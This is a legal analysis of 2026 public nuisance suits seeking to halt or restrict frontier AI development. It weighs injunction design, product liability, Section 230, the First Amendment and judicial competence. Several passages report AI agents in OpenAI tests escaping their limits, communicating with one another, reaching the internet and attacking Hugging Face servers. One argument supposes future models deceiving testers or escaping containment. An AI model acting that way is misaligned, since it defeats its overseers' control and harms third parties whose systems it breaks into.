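Carmakers know that some of their cars will kill people, and selling cars is still lawful. A company that knows of a danger cannot plead ignorance, but it can argue that the benefits justify the danger, and nuisance law requires a judge to consider that argument. Amodei's remark shows the difficulty, because he also gave a 75 percent chance that AI goes well. His figure covers the future of AI as a whole, including what governments and other companies do with it. A judge would need to know how much danger Anthropic's next model adds, which the figure does not measure. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI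 Armageddon?* reported that lawyers had doubts about such suits before the nonprofits filed theirs.

The nonprofits' best reply is that they use the admissions to prove only part of their case. The admissions help to show that the possible harm is very serious and that the companies knew of it, which defendants in nuisance cases usually dispute. When the court then weighs the risks against the benefits, the nonprofits can point out that the companies would collect the profits while the public bears much of the risk.

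They also write that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. That seems roughly right, but airlines, drug companies and nuclear plants answer to regulators who enforce statutes written for those industries. The comparison is therefore a good argument for a licensing law for AI, but a weaker one for getting the same result through a nuisance suit. The nonprofits would also have to show that the catastrophe is likely enough to justify an order.

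### How a judge would measure "more capable"

A court can hold a company in contempt only if the court's order made clear what the company had to avoid. An order against "more capable" models is hard to make clear because an AI system has many abilities, and they do not all improve together.

Suppose a company's best system on November 12 scored 80 on a programming test and 60 on a biology test, and its new system scores 75 and 70. If the tests count equally, the average has risen from 70 to 72.5 and the company has broken the order. If programming counts three times as much as biology, the average has fallen from 75 to 73.75 and the company has obeyed it. A judge could avoid choosing weights by forbidding improvement on any test, but that rule would prohibit most routine updates, including one that made a model better at recognizing dangerous requests.

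Developers also learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training, but the nonprofits want to forbid them to develop it. A judge would therefore need something measurable in advance, such as the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But companies keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computation. They can also improve a system without training a new model, by giving it better tools or by running many copies together, as in the July attack.

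The baseline would set each company's limit at its own best system, so a company that was behind on November 12 could not catch up with products its competitors could keep selling. If the baseline included unreleased models, companies would also have to disclose them to the court.

The nonprofits can reply that courts regularly enforce imprecise orders. In *Gallo*, the Supreme Court of California upheld an order that forbade alleged gang members to annoy or harass residents, despite the objection that those words were too vague. AI companies rank their own models whenever they announce one, and they know when they are starting a training run meant to produce a better model than the last. A judge could forbid training runs above a fixed size, appoint an independent expert to test doubtful cases, and require a company to ask before going ahead. This would work reasonably well for the next large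 model but would not catch a long series of small improvements, so a workable order would probably be narrower than the one the nonprofits requested.

The word "autonomously" in their second order raises a similar difficulty. An engineer might approve a hundred experiments designed by an AI system without reading any of them closely. The judge could require a named person to approve each experiment and record the reasons. That would be easy to check, though it would not guarantee that the person had thought about the experiment.

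### Rivals that the order would not bind

An injunction binds the parties and those who act in concert with them, so it would not stop a Chinese laboratory or an American company the nonprofits did not sue. If a rival could match the frozen models a year later and then overtake them, the order would delay the danger by about a year, and the company that took the lead might be less careful. The Trump administration has avoided large-scale regulation partly because it fears losing to China, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports.

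The companies might also move their training out of California. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the Supreme Court of California held that the UCL presumptively does not apply to conduct outside the state. SpaceX has its headquarters in Texas and could raise this point immediately. The others could raise it after moving their training, although decisions made at a Californian head office would still tie the conduct to the state.

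The nonprofits have a good answer, which is that competition is part of what they are trying to fix. A company that stops alone loses ground to the other four, so each has a reason to continue even if all would prefer to slow down. Some of the companies' chief executives have supported slowing down to let safety measures catch up, according to ABC News. But companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk an antitrust suit. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a complaint that accuses four of them of making such an agreement. If a judge ordered all five to stop, none would fall behind the others, and they would be stopping because of a court order rather than a private agreement. How much this would help depends on how far ahead of everyone else the five are, and on whether they would use the time to make their systems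 safer.

### Whether incomplete understanding means lack of control

The nonprofits call frontier models "black boxes" that their makers do not fully understand, and conclude that the makers cannot protect the public from them. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, objects that the nonprofits tend to treat incomplete understanding as if it meant the makers could not meaningfully control the models. Nobody can predict aircraft, medicines or financial markets with complete certainty either, but societies permit them because people can test, limit and monitor the risks. Hetzscholdt would instead ask whether the controls available for AI are adequate for the likelihood and severity of the harm.

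The nonprofits can answer that their evidence is about control as well as understanding. Unlike a medicine in a clinical trial that nobody fully understands, OpenAI's agents found ways around the limits placed on them. They communicated with one another and reached the internet, although OpenAI had tried to prevent both.

This is a strong reply, but the same facts also support a smaller remedy than a freeze. To get a freeze, the nonprofits need to show that no adequate controls exist. If California's account of OpenAI's testing is right, the attack shows only that one company failed to use controls it could have used.

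The first order also does not fit the incidents in the complaint. They all involved systems that existed before November 12, which the order would leave in use, so even full compliance would not prevent another attack like the one in July. The nonprofits see the incidents as early signs of worse to come, and write that today's systems "are the least capable they will ever be." That is a fair reason to worry about future models, but if current models are already out of control, a court would have at least as much reason to deal with them first.

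### A freeze compared with safer testing

The 2026 plaintiffs have asked for very different limits on development:

| Plaintiff | Limit on development | Could the company still build a more capable model? |
|---|---|---|
| California | An end to testing without adequate safeguards | Yes, in a secure and monitored environment |
| Florida, in a September motion | No new OpenAI models without outside oversight | Yes, if outsiders oversee the work |
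| Some of the eight states that sued in October | No self-improving OpenAI models unless the company can ensure their alignment with human values | Yes, except for self-improving models that fail this condition |
| The four nonprofits | No systems above each company's level on November 12 | No |

Florida is an exception among the ten states because its motion asks a judge to restrict OpenAI's development of models while the case continues. The state also wants to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Claims Journal reported on November 13 that the motion was still pending.

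An order for safer testing would be more practical in some ways. Without having to define capability, a judge can ask whether a company isolated its test network and whether anyone was watching the agents. The order would also directly address the harm that has already happened. OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to argue that outside checks are unworkable, because both signed a White House accord on September 29 that asks companies to commission them. EconoTimes notes that the accord has no mandatory timeline or sanction, but a court order could include both.

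The nonprofits argue for a freeze on the grounds that safer testing helps only if the tests can detect the danger and the safeguards can contain it. If a future model could deceive its testers or escape any enclosure, better procedures might create false confidence, and the first serious failure might be irreversible. This argument depends on what future models will be like, so it is much harder to prove than a flaw in a test network. Florida's remedy falls between safer testing and a freeze, since development could continue but the company would no longer be the only judge of whether it was safe.

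### Where the case stands

The nonprofits' suit was 23 days old on December 5, 2026. As far as published filings and press reports show, the nonprofits had not by then moved for a preliminary injunction, no defendant had responded in court, and the court had set no hearing. When the nonprofits sued, Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately reply to reporters.

A defendant served on the day of filing would have until December 14 to respond, and later service would extend the deadline. The companies will most likely respond first with a demurrer, an objection that the plaintiffs have no legal claim even if everything they allege is true. A ruling on it could settle whether the UCL covers AI development at all, before anyone presents evidence about the risk. The companies will probably have to make that argument in state court. The complaint relies on state law, and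 federal rules generally prevent defendants from moving such a case to federal court on the ground that the parties come from different states if any defendant is at home in the state where the plaintiff sued. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all headquartered in California.

An order made in the first weeks would have kept the companies roughly where they were. By the time of a trial, the companies may have released several generations of models above the November 12 level, and the same order would require them to withdraw products that many customers depend on. A judge would find that much harder to grant. The nonprofits therefore have good reason to seek a preliminary injunction early, but to get one they would have to support their claims with sworn evidence and post a bond.

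## The argument that public nuisance law should not reach AI products

Florida, California and the nonprofits want judges to apply public nuisance law to AI, though several courts have refused to apply it to lead paint and opioids. The American Law Institute revived public nuisance in its second Restatement of Torts, but it now largely agrees with those courts. Its third Restatement calls nuisance "an inapt vehicle" for dealing with dangerous products and recommends product liability instead. *Fourth Circuit Revives Problematic Public Nuisance Claim* (Alexander, 2025) cites that view in criticizing a recent opioid ruling.

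### A doctrine about land and highways

For most of its history, public nuisance law was about places. A typical defendant had blocked a road, polluted a river or run a foul-smelling trade near houses, and a judge could end the problem by ordering the defendant to stop. Critics say the doctrine therefore never developed the rules that product cases need, such as what counts as a defective design or an adequate warning. Abney and Kalas (2025), in *The Fourth Circuit Supercharges Public Nuisance Litigation in West Virginia and Beyond*, describe the product suits as an attempt by plaintiffs' lawyers to open a new area of mass tort litigation, and say most courts have been skeptical.

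Public nuisance law has covered more than this account suggests. Courts also treated gambling houses, diseased animals and gunpowder stored in towns as public nuisances, and California's definition covers anything injurious to health. But in nearly all the old cases the defendant could end the danger personally, by closing the gambling house or moving the gunpowder, while a company usually cannot end the danger from a product it has already sold.

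### Control over what users do

Rhode Island sued the makers of lead pigment in 1999, and in 2006 a jury found three of them liable for a public nuisance. The Rhode Island Supreme Court overturned the verdict 4–0 in *State v. Lead Industries, Ass'n, Inc* (2008). According to Goodwin's *Rhode Island High Court Rejects State's Public Nuisance Claim* (2008), it did so mainly because the companies did not control the paint when it did its damage. The main remedy for a nuisance is abatement, and a company can hardly abate something that other people own. According to Simpson Thacher's *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association, Inc* (2008), the ruling spared the companies more than $2 billion in costs.

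The Oklahoma Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). A trial judge had ordered the company to pay $465 million toward one year of programs against opioid addiction. The higher court reversed, partly because Johnson & Johnson had no control over its drugs once they passed through wholesalers, pharmacies and doctors to patients. The company had also sold only about 3 percent of the opioids prescribed in the state.

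Critics argue that a chatbot's user asks the question and decides what to do with the answer. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) makes this argument about the man accused of the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, who had used ChatGPT beforehand. It argues that his questions need not have raised alarms, since someone afraid of school shootings might also ask what would happen after one. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal.

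In California, a defendant can be liable for a public nuisance even if it no longer controls the product. In *ConAgra*, the lead paint case, the appeal court asked whether the companies had helped to create the nuisance, regardless of who owned the houses by then. The decision binds trial judges in San Francisco, where two of the AI suits are pending. The case also shows how much a nuisance award can shrink. After the appeal court excluded newer houses, the trial judge cut the abatement fund from $1.15 billion to $409 million. The three companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, 19 years after the litigation began.

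The control objection is also weaker against a chatbot than against paint, even in a state that follows Rhode Island. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers, produces every answer there, and can change the system for all users at once. It also monitors some of what users do. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement of a feature that may alert a person's chosen contact if automated systems and trained reviewers detect serious talk of self-harm. A company that can do this has more control over how its product is used than a paint manufacturer had. The objection is stronger when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then run a copy that the developer cannot recall.

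Opioid distributors are a closer comparison, because they kept supplying the same pharmacies and could see what each one ordered. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation* (2025) that over-distribution of opioids can create a public nuisance under West Virginia law. The three distributors set monthly limits for each pharmacy but often raised a limit when a pharmacy came close to it. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders above its limit for one pharmacy and reported 16 of them to the Drug Enforcement Administration as suspicious.

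An AI company that sees repeated signs of danger in a user's conversations and keeps serving that user looks similar to the drug distributors. But the federal Controlled Substances Act required the distributors to guard against the diversion of legal drugs into illegal use, and the Fourth Circuit relied heavily on that duty. No comparable federal statute specifies which users AI companies must refuse, so a judge would have to find that duty in the common law.

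*Huntington* is also a federal court's prediction of state law. West Virginia's highest court had declined to say whether nuisance covers opioid distribution, as the law firm Dechert reports, and that court could still reject the prediction. Alexander objects that federal judges should not create new state-law claims or remedies without the state court's guidance. The distributors also have not lost, because the Fourth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court, where the local governments have proposed a $2.5 billion abatement plan, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court resurrects West Virginia opioid lawsuit* (2025).

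### Whether many private injuries make a public one

As a second ground, the Rhode Island court held that the state had not shown, and could not show, any interference with a public right, in a passage quoted by the defense lawyer Bexis (2008). It gave air, water and public rights of way as examples of what the public holds in common, and said that adding up many people's private rights does not produce a public right. On this view, the terrible injury to a child poisoned by paint at home is a private one.

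Critics can say the same of chatbots with even more confidence, since a conversation is usually more private than a house. They also warn that if injuring many people were enough to make a product a public nuisance, a government could apply the label to almost any popular product. Cars, alcohol and kitchen knives all injure large numbers of people every year.

The courts on the other side looked for a harm to the community beyond the injuries to individuals. In *ConAgra*, the California court treated housing as a resource a community depends on, like water or electricity, and found a shared interest in homes that do not poison children. In *Huntington*, the nuisance was the condition of the whole area, where more than 10 percent of nearly 150,000 residents were or had been addicted to opioids. The Fourth Circuit described "widespread harm" to the city and county. An epidemic on that scale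 burdens people who never took the drugs, because it crowds hospitals, overstretches police and leaves children in need of foster care.

This seems the better test, because it explains why an epidemic differs from a long list of accidents. It is also hard for anyone suing over chatbots to meet. Florida would do better to show how ChatGPT has harmed schools, hospitals or public safety in general than to add more examples of individual users who came to harm.

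### Whether nuisance would swallow product liability

A person who sues over a defective product has to identify the defect, connect it to a particular injury and meet a deadline, which limits what a manufacturer can owe. A government suing for nuisance may avoid all three requirements. In California, no lapse of time can legalize a public nuisance, so a company might be liable for a product it stopped selling decades earlier. The Oklahoma court feared such perpetual liability. The state had appealed for more money, seeking about $9.3 billion to fund its programs for 20 years.

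A legislature can bar common-law nuisance claims over the sale of products, and Ohio's had already done so when a federal judge ordered the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart to pay two counties about $650 million to abate the effects of opioids. The Ohio Supreme Court held in December 2024 that the state's Product Liability Act abolishes such claims, including those that seek only abatement. The ruling interprets one statute, so it offers little guidance on how far nuisance extends in states without a similar law.

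Defenders of nuisance law answer that product liability mainly pays people after they are hurt. It gives a state no obvious way to stop a danger to everyone, and an individual plaintiff may accept a settlement that leaves the danger in place. An ordinary defect case would also fail the nuisance test in *ConAgra*, which requires proof that the company knowingly promoted a dangerous use.

For AI, the objection also depends on whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI has argued that it is not in three private suits over the Florida State University shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If OpenAI is right, nuisance law cannot displace product liability for ChatGPT, because product liability does not apply to it. Ohio's statute might not help an AI company either, since it defines a product as tangible property. OpenAI can still argue that negligence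 law is enough, but it would have trouble arguing in one court that ChatGPT is not a product and in another that only product liability should govern it.

Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, took a different view in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son, who had been using the company's chatbot app, died by suicide. Rinkerman reports that Conway allowed product liability claims to proceed, holding that the app may count as a product. She ruled only on whether the complaint was adequate, not on whether the app was defective or caused the death.

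### Federal law and federal policy

The U.S. Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a federal statute can preempt, or override, a state's tort law. Congress can do this by saying so in the statute, by regulating a field so completely that it leaves no room for the states, or by imposing rules that conflict with state law. AI companies can point to the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026, quoted by Rinkerman, which call for a federal framework to "prevent a fragmented patchwork of state regulations." Florida and California could easily become part of such a patchwork. A company that trains one model for the whole country would in practice have to comply nationwide with the strictest order from any state judge.

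Recommendations to Congress and policy preferences do not preempt state law. To override a state judge's order, the companies would need a federal statute, or a valid regulation made under one, that conflicts with it. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law overriding state tort claims about AI. The patchwork argument is therefore weak as a complete defense, though it is a serious reason for Congress to act, and a judge might consider it when deciding how broad an injunction should be.

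Displacement is related to preemption but is a separate doctrine. It applies when Congress legislates in an area where federal judges have already made common law, as in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). The AI plaintiffs rely on state law, so the companies would have to meet the harder test for preemption.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what other people post. A plaintiff may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider." Where the section applies, it overrides inconsistent state law, including nuisance law.

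An AI company can argue that a chatbot resembles a search engine because other people wrote the text it was trained on and the user supplied the question. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT gave facts available from public sources would support this argument. But Section 230 counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. A search engine shows a page that someone else wrote, whereas ChatGPT composes a new answer, even if similar information exists elsewhere.

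The defense is stronger when a chatbot merely quotes or links to a website, and weakest when a plaintiff objects to a design choice. For example, Florida's request to stop OpenAI from collecting young children's data without a parent's consent would not treat the company as a publisher.

### The First Amendment

The U.S. Supreme Court's leading decision against censorship by injunction was a public nuisance case. A 1925 Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a nuisance, and a county attorney used it against a Minneapolis weekly that had accused officials of tolerating gangsters. The court struck down the law in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Since then, judges have strongly presumed that an order forbidding speech in advance is unconstitutional, even when the speaker might have to pay damages afterward.

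If a chatbot's answers are speech, a court order controlling them is vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that they are speech, comparing its chatbots to characters in video games, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Judge Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage." But the Free Speech Center reports that she also let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights. That could matter more, because limits on chatbots also affect users' freedom to receive information, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* notes, and a court could protect that freedom without deciding that the chatbot itself is speaking.

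The free-speech group FIRE argued that the ruling broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new technologies. The group has a point, since a user who asks about medicine or politics receives words, and a state that could forbid some of them could control what people learn. Judge Conway later refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, so the ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view.

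The usual reply is that an order may restrict conduct even if it incidentally affects speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent New York from closing a bookstore as a nuisance over prostitution on the premises. The closure had nothing to do with the books. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University makes a similar argument against OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

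*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's motion of September 28, 2026 asks the court to restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and to stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. A ban on "I" would directly restrict wording, and OpenAI could challenge it as a prior restraint under *Near v. Minnesota*. An order against misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety would be much easier to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising.

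A limit on building models is harder to classify. Federal appeals courts have recognized computer code as speech but have also allowed restrictions aimed at what the code does when it runs. An order aimed at dangerous capabilities would probably have a better chance of being upheld than one aimed at the opinions or information a model might express.

### OpenAI's response to Florida

OpenAI's first move in Florida's suit was to take the case to federal court on July 2, 2026, arguing that the count based on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act raised a federal question, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as*. Florida called the move "preposterous." In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). A state judge will now decide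 whether the nuisance claim is valid.

Outside court, OpenAI has defended its record on children. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports a spokesperson's statement that the company predicts users' ages and gives its more protective version to anyone whose age is uncertain. If those protections work, they bear on whether OpenAI's conduct is unreasonable, but not on whether nuisance is the right claim. OpenAI has offered fuller legal defenses in private suits over shootings, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a company is not liable when criminals use factual information. It could raise both defenses against Florida.

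OpenAI could also cite a 2001 Florida case in which a state appeal court rejected Miami-Dade County's suit to have gun makers' business methods declared a public nuisance and their guns redesigned. The court saw the suit as an attempt to regulate firearms through the judiciary. Florida would have to explain how its own request for a redesign of ChatGPT differs, perhaps by stressing that OpenAI continues to run ChatGPT, whereas gun makers give up their guns when they sell them.

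Florida's suit may have effects even if the state loses. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Calvert (2026) says the suit likely offers a "plaintiff's playbook" against chatbot companies. Calvert adds that lawmakers can also use it to identify alleged problems they might forbid by statute. Critics of nuisance law would much prefer that second use, because a legislature can set rules for every company in advance.

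### When the developer is running the tests

Most of these objections assume that a company sold or supplied something and a user then caused the harm. Neither was true of the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents escaped during OpenAI's own tests. The attack resembles the old gunpowder cases more than the lead paint cases. In *Myers v. Malcolm* (1844), a New York court treated a large quantity of gunpowder, kept in a poorly secured wooden building near other buildings, as a public nuisance. The owner had not sold it to anyone and could have made the town safer by moving it.

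The product liability objection mostly does not apply, because there was no sale. OpenAI also cannot blame a criminal user. Section 230 gives it little protection, because the commands used in the attack came from its own agents and not from someone else's posts. The First Amendment does not protect breaking into a server, even though the agents did it by writing text and code, and an order to isolate a test network would not restrict anyone's opinions.

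The public-right objection still applies, because a hacked company may have only a private grievance. Critics can add that California's computer crime statute already lets the owner of a hacked computer sue for damages and an injunction, so the state does not need nuisance law to fill a gap. Supporters of nuisance suits can reply that each owner can be expected to protect only itself, and that the next victim does not yet know it needs protection.

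The target of an attack also matters. Stan reports that Florida's motion cites an attack on RubyGems, a service programmers use to download shared code. Tampering with a source that many programs rely on would be more like polluting a river than breaking into one house, because it would expose people who had never heard of OpenAI. California's case will be strongest where it can prove dangers of this kind.

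Florida's problem is that its complaint and motion describe different dangers. The complaint, filed before the July attack, treats the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT as the nuisance. In the motion, the state relies partly on agents that attacked other people's systems, and asks the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Judges are usually reluctant to grant a temporary order against conduct that the complaint does not cover. Unless Florida amends its complaint, OpenAI can argue that the state is using a case about ChatGPT to regulate how the company develops new models.

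## The argument that judges should not decide technological risk in advance

Even if nuisance law fits AI, judges may be the wrong people to apply it. Critics who take this view object to ex ante judgment, in which a court rules on a risk before any harm has occurred. A judge awarding damages for a poisoned river can hear evidence of what the poison did, but a judge asked to halt the training of an AI model has to predict what the model would do and what the public would lose without it.

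Judges have more help when an agency has studied the question first. *The Role of the Courts in Risk Management* (Stewart, 1986) distinguishes the review of an agency's decision from a suit that asks a court for an injunction in the first instance. The 2026 plaintiffs want such injunctions, so the judge would have no agency findings to start from.

### Problems with many centers

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) argued that some problems are unsuited to courts, no matter how able the judge is. In a court case, the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. This kind of participation stops working when a decision has so many side effects that nobody can say who should be heard. Fuller called such problems "polycentric," or many-centered, and compared them to a spider web, where a pull on one strand changes the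 tension in all the others. Pulling twice as hard may snap a strand and produce a different pattern of tension.

In one of Fuller's examples, a court tries to set the price of aluminum. Raising it by three cents a pound changes the demand for dozens of other materials, and raising it by four cents affects a different set of people. In another, a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at a crossing. If the crossing is like all the others on the line, the railway may have to build underpasses at every one, and accidents during the blasting could kill more people than the underpasses save. A suit between the railway and one injured person is a poor way to find out whether they would.

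The freeze on more capable models that the four nonprofits want is polycentric in this sense. Where a judge set the limit would affect which company leads, what customers can buy and how quickly foreign laboratories catch up. An order telling OpenAI to isolate its test network would have far fewer effects outside the company. Fuller thought almost every case had some polycentric elements, and that the question was when they predominated. The argument is therefore strong against the nonprofits' remedy but fairly weak against California's.

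### Old risks and new ones

In *Safety and the Second Best* (1985), Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer, argued that courts treat new "public risks" more harshly than the older risks they would replace. He used the term for risks, such as those of vaccines and power plants, that a central producer spreads thinly over a very large number of people.

Suppose an old drug kills 100 patients a year and a new drug that would replace it kills 10. The families of the 10 can sue the new drug's maker. The 90 people the new drug saves each year do not know who they are, so none of them will appear in court. A judge who sees only the 10 deaths may keep the new drug off the market, and the old drug would then go on killing 100 patients a year.

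The manufacturer of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, withdrew it from the American market in 1983 while defending suits that blamed it for birth defects. Later research did not support the claim, and a drug with the same active ingredients went on sale in the United States in 2013. Huber's *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, first presented to a symposium of engineers in 1985, concluded that courts deal adequately with private risks but that agencies should manage public ones.

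The main reply to Huber is that he neglected the cases that never reach court. *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, by the legal scholars Clayton Gillette and James Krier, accepts that a central aim is to minimize the combined cost of risks and of avoiding them. But people exposed to public risks often do not sue, because each person's loss is small, slow to appear or hard to trace. The legal system may then restrain new technologies too little. *Institutional Biases in the Legal System's Risk Assessments* similarly argues that managing risk through courts requires "a class of parties interested in using that forum."

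An attorney general can sue on behalf of people who would never do so themselves, which removes much of this obstacle. Such a suit does not help the people who would have benefited from a technology that a court stops. An AI company can point to those benefits in the nuisance balancing test, but it can prove the value of its existing products much more easily than the value of a model nobody has used. This difficulty seems to be the most serious objection to a long freeze, though it has little force against a short delay.

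### Judges compared with expert agencies

The U.S. Supreme Court has often told judges to leave technological risk to agencies. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), an appeals court had rejected a federal rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel because it found the agency's procedures too thin. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges may not invent extra procedures for agencies and that Congress and the state legislatures should decide whether to try nuclear power. Judge David Bazelon, who wrote the reversed decision, agreed that such choices belong to elected representatives or to officials accountable to them. He thought a court should make sure that the agency has been thorough and has disclosed its assumptions and doubts.

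*Baltimore Gas* (1983) concerned the same rule, in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would not leak. The Supreme Court allowed this, saying that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science, a court "must generally be at its most deferential." Japanese courts have been less deferential and have stopped reactors that the national regulator had cleared.

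The fullest comparison of judges with agencies is in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). In 2004 eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued five power companies that together emitted 650 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, about 10 percent of the emissions from human activity in the United States. The plaintiffs called the emissions a public nuisance under federal common law and asked a judge to cap them and lower the cap each year for at least a decade. The Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs because Congress had already given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over those emissions.

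Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion added that an expert agency is "surely better equipped to do the job" than individual judges, for several reasons:

- Judges lack an agency's scientific, economic and technological resources.
- They decide on the evidence the parties present, and cannot commission studies, convene panels of experts or invite comments from the public.
- One trial judge's decision does not bind another, so similar companies could face different limits.
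- Setting a limit means weighing environmental benefits against energy needs and economic disruption, a task Congress had assigned to the EPA.

These are good reasons to prefer an agency to a court when the agency has the necessary power. Under the ruling, the plaintiffs would have lost even if the EPA had decided not to regulate the emissions at all, because Congress had given that decision to the EPA. The legal scholar Douglas Kysar criticized this part of the ruling in *Supreme Court Decision Is Good, Bad and Ugly for U.S. Climate Policy*. In a passage quoted in Somberg's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly in the AEP v. CT* (2011), he described American government as "a web of interconnected nodes," in which courts should be able to act when other branches do not.

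Congress has not given any agency power over the development of AI models comparable to the EPA's power over emissions. If a judge declines to act, the developer decides how much risk the public should bear, so refusing an order is also a decision about risk. Critics can answer that the two decisions are not equivalent, because an order uses the state's power to stop a business, and the party asking for that should have to prove its case. Otherwise, they can argue, anyone who could imagine a disaster could close a laboratory. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the plaintiff, but not a reason for a court to refuse to hear the evidence.

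The objection about democratic authority is also weaker under state law. California's legislature enacted the nuisance statute and told courts to abate nuisances, and the state's trial judges stand for election. Still, the statute's 1872 definition of nuisance gives a judge little guidance on how much risk from AI is acceptable. An imminent-hazard statute would give the court clearer authority.

Judges can modify an injunction as the facts change, although critics say they cannot. They can also appoint a special master, an outsider who supervises compliance and reports back. Changes may still come too slowly, because a judge usually waits for one of the parties to ask, and a limit based on this year's models may make little sense next year. Agencies can be slow too. The EPA did not issue limits for existing power plants until 2015, eleven years after the states sued, and the Supreme Court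 suspended those limits in 2016 before they took effect.

### Reserve Mining: closing a plant over an uncertain risk

The Reserve Mining Company processed low-grade iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota. Under a permit the state had granted in 1947, it flushed about 67,000 tons of waste rock into Lake Superior every day. From 1969, federal and state officials tried and failed to stop the dumping through conferences and state court proceedings. The United States sued in February 1972, and three states and several environmental groups later joined the case.

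The case concerned water pollution until June 1973, when the plaintiffs alleged that the waste contained asbestos-like fibers. The fibers were in Duluth's drinking water and Silver Bay's air. Asbestos was known to cause cancer in workers who inhaled large amounts, but nobody knew whether much smaller amounts were dangerous or whether swallowing the fibers was harmful.

The trial judge, Miles Lord, did several things that judges cannot do under Ginsburg's later opinion. He appointed neutral scientists, who supervised studies of the air, the lake and human tissue. The tissue study compared samples from recently deceased Duluth residents who had drunk the city's water for at least 15 years with samples from Houston, where the water did not contain the fibers at issue. The scientists found virtually no fibers that could have come from Reserve. The main court-appointed expert, Arnold Brown of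 the Mayo Clinic, concluded that "it is not an emergency situation." But he also said that, as a physician, he would want a known human carcinogen removed from the environment if possible.

On April 20, 1974, after 139 days of trial and more than 100 witnesses, Lord ordered the plant to stop its discharges immediately, which meant closing it. He found that the discharges endangered thousands of people and that Reserve had refused to plan for disposal on land. The company had claimed that land disposal was impossible, but its own documents showed that it had studied the option, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company*. The plant employed about 3,000 people and produced 12 percent of the nation's iron ore, according to Resources' *Compromise on taconite*.

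The closure lasted about two days before three appeals judges suspended the order after an evening hearing on April 22. In June they extended the suspension for 70 days, on condition that Reserve prepare a plan to end the pollution. Judge Myron Bright (1974), in *Reserve Mining Company v. United States*, explained that the fiber counts could be wrong by a factor of nine in either direction, and that nobody knew what level was safe. Lord had resolved every doubt in favor of health, which Bright called "a legislative policy judgment, not a judicial one."

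The full appeals court decided *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* in March 1975. Judge Bright (1975) wrote that the discharges were a potential threat to health, serious enough to justify an injunction, but that the danger was not imminent. Reserve had to reduce its air emissions promptly and either move its waste disposal to land within a reasonable time or close the plant. By then the company was proposing to spend about $243 million on the change.

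Reserve and the state argued over where to put the waste. In January 1976 the appeals court removed Lord from the case for bias and for deliberately disregarding its earlier decision, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Lord* (1976). The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976) records that in October the court upheld a deadline of July 7, 1977, unless the parties settled on a site. The dumping did not end until 1980. At 67,000 tons a day, it had added about 24 million tons to the lake in each full year of operation.

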